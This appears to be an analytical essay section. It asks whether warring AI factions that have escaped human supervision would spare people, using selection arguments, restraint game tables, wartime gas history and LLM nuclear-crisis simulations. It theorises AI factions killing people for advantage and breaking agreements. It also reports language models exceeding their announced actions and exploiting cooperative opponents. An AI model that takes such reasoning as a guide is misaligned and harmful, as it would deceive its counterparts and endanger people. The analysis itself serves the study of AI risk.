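The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet all three, because there will be many different systems, new ones will copy or build on old ones, and the most effective will spread. In an example close to the case of a faction that spares people, he argues that an AI that must never break the law will generally do worse than one that must only avoid getting caught, because the less scrupulous AI has more options, even if it seldom uses them. He adds that many generations of AI could pass within minutes, so selection could act far faster than it does on animals.

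Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that selection works differently when someone with foresight does the selecting. They compare AI development to the domestication of animals. People could choose AI systems for docility and obedience, and even a ruthless market need not favour selfish ones. But they accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AI systems that "go feral" and compete without human supervision, as the factions in this scenario would already have done.

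Their reasoning still applies inside a faction, because an intelligent faction would design its own successors. If it wanted them to care about people, it could check that they did before making more copies. Boudry and Friederich also point out that natural selection weakens when designers borrow improvements from one another. A restrained faction could copy a rival's better factories without copying its indifference to people, though it would still lack any advantage the rival gets from killing them. So selection would happen mainly when one faction destroyed or outgrew another. With only a handful of factions, the values that survived could easily be a matter of luck.

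### Carlsmith's harder problem

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed the argument more fully in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*. The talk is about good values in general over the very long run, after machines have taken over all the work. He thinks people often confuse two problems. One is an arms race, in which every side would prefer smaller arsenals and so would gain from an agreement. The other, which is harder to deal with, is a rival whose values themselves make it more competitive. Carlsmith's extreme example is a "locust", which wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. It might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and nobody could persuade it to stop for its own good, because it would be doing what it wants. He lists moral constraints and a need to protect frail human beings among the traits that could put good values at a disadvantage.

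He admits the comparison is a little unfair, because he can choose whichever rival makes good values look weakest. A real rival might have scruples too, or something fragile of its own to protect. He also doubts that competitors can be put in a single ranking, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land.

A commenter on the talk put the chance that defenders would have the advantage in space at about 80%, which would let slower-growing factions keep what they held. Carlsmith is surprised that people are so confident of this. Even if they are right, a defender's advantage between galaxies would do little to protect people in a war on Earth, where both sides' machines are within easy reach.

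The usual remedy for locusts is to restrict competition, by preventing anyone from creating them or by stopping them from growing powerful. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably need some restriction, but he finds it frightening, because control that strong could become tyrannical or stop all progress. AI factions at war would have nobody above them to impose such control, so they would have to restrain each other.

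### If both sides hold back

A handicap is relative, so a faction that spares people falls behind only if its rivals don't spare them too. This is the main reply to the selection argument. Suppose two equal factions, A and B, are at war, sparing people carries a 10% handicap, and *m* is 10. The contest formula gives A these chances of winning:

| | B spares people | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A spares people | 50% | 26% |
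| A does not | 74% | 50% |

Each side has a 50% chance of winning whether both show restraint or neither does. A faction with even faint concern for people would therefore prefer mutual restraint, and a faction with no concern would lose nothing by it. But whatever B does, A can raise its chance of winning by 24 percentage points by dropping its restraint. So a faction with only faint concern would want an agreement, but would break it if it could do so safely.

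How much A would have to care about people to hold back depends on how many its restraint would save. Suppose people survive only if both sides spare them. If B is holding back, A should too if it is willing to give up at least 24% of the prize to save everyone, which is about 240 times Greenblatt's threshold for large concern. If B is not holding back, people die whatever A does, so A has no reason to accept the disadvantage, however much it cares. Two factions that both cared enough could still kill everyone if neither trusted the other to hold back.

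If each side's attacks would kill a different half of humanity, A would save half by holding back alone. It should do so if it is willing to give up at least 48% of the prize to save everyone. These thresholds fall quickly when the handicap is smaller or the war less decisive. With a 1% handicap and an *m* of 3.42, A gains less than one percentage point by dropping its restraint.

Restraint could even lead to more deaths. Suppose B would kill everyone still alive if it won, and A wins half the time if it attacks freely but only 26% of the time if it alone holds back. More people then survive on average if A attacks freely, unless its own attacks would kill more than about 48% of the people still alive. A faction that cared only about the number of survivors would then kill hundreds of millions of people to improve its chance of protecting the rest.

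### Detection and retaliation

How much a faction gains by breaking an agreement depends on how soon the other side notices and stops holding back too. If a handicap matters in proportion to how long it lasts, a faction that cheats for a tenth of the war gives its rival an average handicap of 1% and gains 2.5 percentage points, compared with 24 if it cheated for the whole war. A faction at Greenblatt's threshold would keep the agreement only if it expected to be caught within about a 250th of the war, or a day and a half in a year-long war. This assumes that everyone would die if the agreement broke down. Even being caught that quickly would do little to deter a single devastating attack, such as an electromagnetic pulse, because most of the gain would come before any response.

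When there are more factions, one that secretly stops holding back adds fewer percentage points to its chance of winning. If ten equal factions all hold back, each has a 10% chance. If one secretly stopped, its chance would rise to 24%. That is more than double, but the gain is 14 points, compared with 24 when there are only two factions. With more factions, less concern for people would therefore be enough for a faction to keep the agreement.

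States at war have sometimes sustained mutual restraint. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), the political scientist James Morrow studied how well states complied with these laws in twentieth-century wars. One side's behaviour depended heavily on the other's, especially when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Compliance was best on chemical and biological weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians. Morrow argues that this is partly because a government can keep control of its gas, whereas any soldier can kill a civilian. When one does, the enemy can't easily tell whether the government ordered it, and may retaliate even if it didn't.

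In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all had large stocks of poison gas, and none of them used it against the others on the battlefield. In June 1943 President Roosevelt promised that the United States would not use gas first, but would retaliate in full if the Axis did. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its leaders feared that the Allies had them too. Fear of retaliation was one reason for restraint, but many officers also disliked gas, their forces were poorly prepared to fight with it, and masks made it much less effective. Each side therefore gave up fairly little by not using it, so the case doesn't show that the threat of retaliation could sustain restraint that came with a 10% handicap.

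### Limits that both sides can recognise

The economist Thomas Schelling thought a ban on gas also worked because it was simple. Enemies could settle on "no gas" without negotiating, while "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. He called this kind of obvious solution a focal point.

Goldstein worries that a war between AI and humanity would have too few focal points. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's civilians and cities, respect a border, or treat prisoners decently, because both sides have something to protect. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory for humans to spare in return. One of his remedies is to make the two sides more alike, perhaps by giving AI systems their own territory.

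Two AI factions would resemble each other much more than either resembled humanity, so they might easily find focal points that protected machines, such as leaving satellites alone, but it would be harder to find one that protected people. A ban on nuclear explosions could work because sensors would detect any violation and nobody could claim that a small explosion didn't count, whereas a ban on attacks that kill too many people would lead to arguments over whether each blackout counted. Cyberattacks would be especially hard to regulate, since the victim might not know who was responsible. Machines might at least obey orders more reliably than soldiers, which would remove one of the obstacles Morrow found to protecting civilians.

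### People who belong to neither side

The threat of retaliation protects people best when they, or someone who needs them, can hit back. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China, because neither victim could retaliate with gas. Germany refrained from using gas against British and American troops while it was murdering huge numbers of prisoners with it. In May 1942, Churchill warned that Britain would use gas against Germany if Germany used it on the Soviet Union. This was only a partial exception, because Britain had its own reasons to protect the Soviet Union, which was doing much of the fighting against Germany.

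Once machines had replaced human workers, people would have no such protector. If B killed a million people who contributed nothing to A's war effort, A would be no weaker and would have a reason to respond only if it cared about them. If B did not care about the people on its own side, killing them in return would not hurt it.

A could instead threaten to resume the attacks on B's machines that it had renounced. B would have good reason to believe the threat if A cared only a little about people, because A would gain militarily by resuming the attacks. If A cared so much that it would hold back even if B did not, its restraint would be more dependable, but B could break the agreement without fearing that A would follow.

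People might get more protection from agreements that factions made for their own benefit. If both sides' machines ran on public power grids, each side might promise not to attack the other's grid, and cities would keep their power as a side effect. The agreement would last only while the machines needed the grids, but after that, neither side would have much reason to attack them.

Hendrycks expects AI systems to cooperate with one another because they can return favours. Once AI systems were far more capable than people, they would gain little by including people in that cooperation, much as humans rarely cooperate with ravens. Reputation might still give people some protection, if somebody cared enough to ask a faction to promise to spare them. A faction that broke that promise could find that others no longer trusted its promises about satellites or borders.

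### Simulated nuclear crises

Experiments with language models offer limited evidence about how AI systems behave in a contest like this. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on those of the Cold War. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intended action, and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, described only in words, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Of the 21 games, nine could run for up to 40 turns, and twelve had deadlines between 12 and 20 turns. Simulated accidents sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one.

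In 95% of games, at least one side reached the level Payne labels tactical nuclear use, though this count seems to include threats against cities, which rank higher on his scale. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times, an accident escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing.

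GPT-5.2 held back the most when there was no deadline, and it lost all four of its games against other models under that condition. With a deadline, it reached the nuclear-use level every time and won six of eight games. When it played a copy of itself without a deadline, both sides held back for all 40 turns and neither scored a knockout. These results resemble the table for factions A and B, in which a side loses ground if it holds back alone but not if its rival also holds back.

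However, the game's rules largely produced this pattern. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and enough territory won the game. The results therefore can't show that restraint would lose a real war, or how much of a handicap it would be.

The models' choices are more informative than their win rates. GPT-5.2 showed restraint while it was slowly losing but abandoned it when a deadline made defeat certain, as desperate human states have done. This suggests that a model's restraint in one test may not persist when the situation is presented differently. In one game it chose nuclear strikes "explicitly avoiding population centers", but an accident turned them into an attack on population centres. Payne also describes an earlier tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which both players do well if they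 cooperate but each can gain by cheating. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models stayed cooperative and did disastrously against hostile ones.

These games differ greatly from a war between AI factions. The models played human leaders with populations, allies and reputations, and several scenarios warned them against looking weak. They were not fighting for goals of their own, and the games had no neutral people for either side to spare. Each game had only two players and no treaties or inspections, and each pairing played only a few times. Newer models have since replaced all three models.

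The games illustrate why promises alone would be a poor basis for mutual restraint. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At higher levels, it usually did more than it had announced, and its opponents failed to adjust even though they could see its record. A faction that relied on a rival's earlier honesty could make the same mistake, so it would need ways to observe what the rival was doing.
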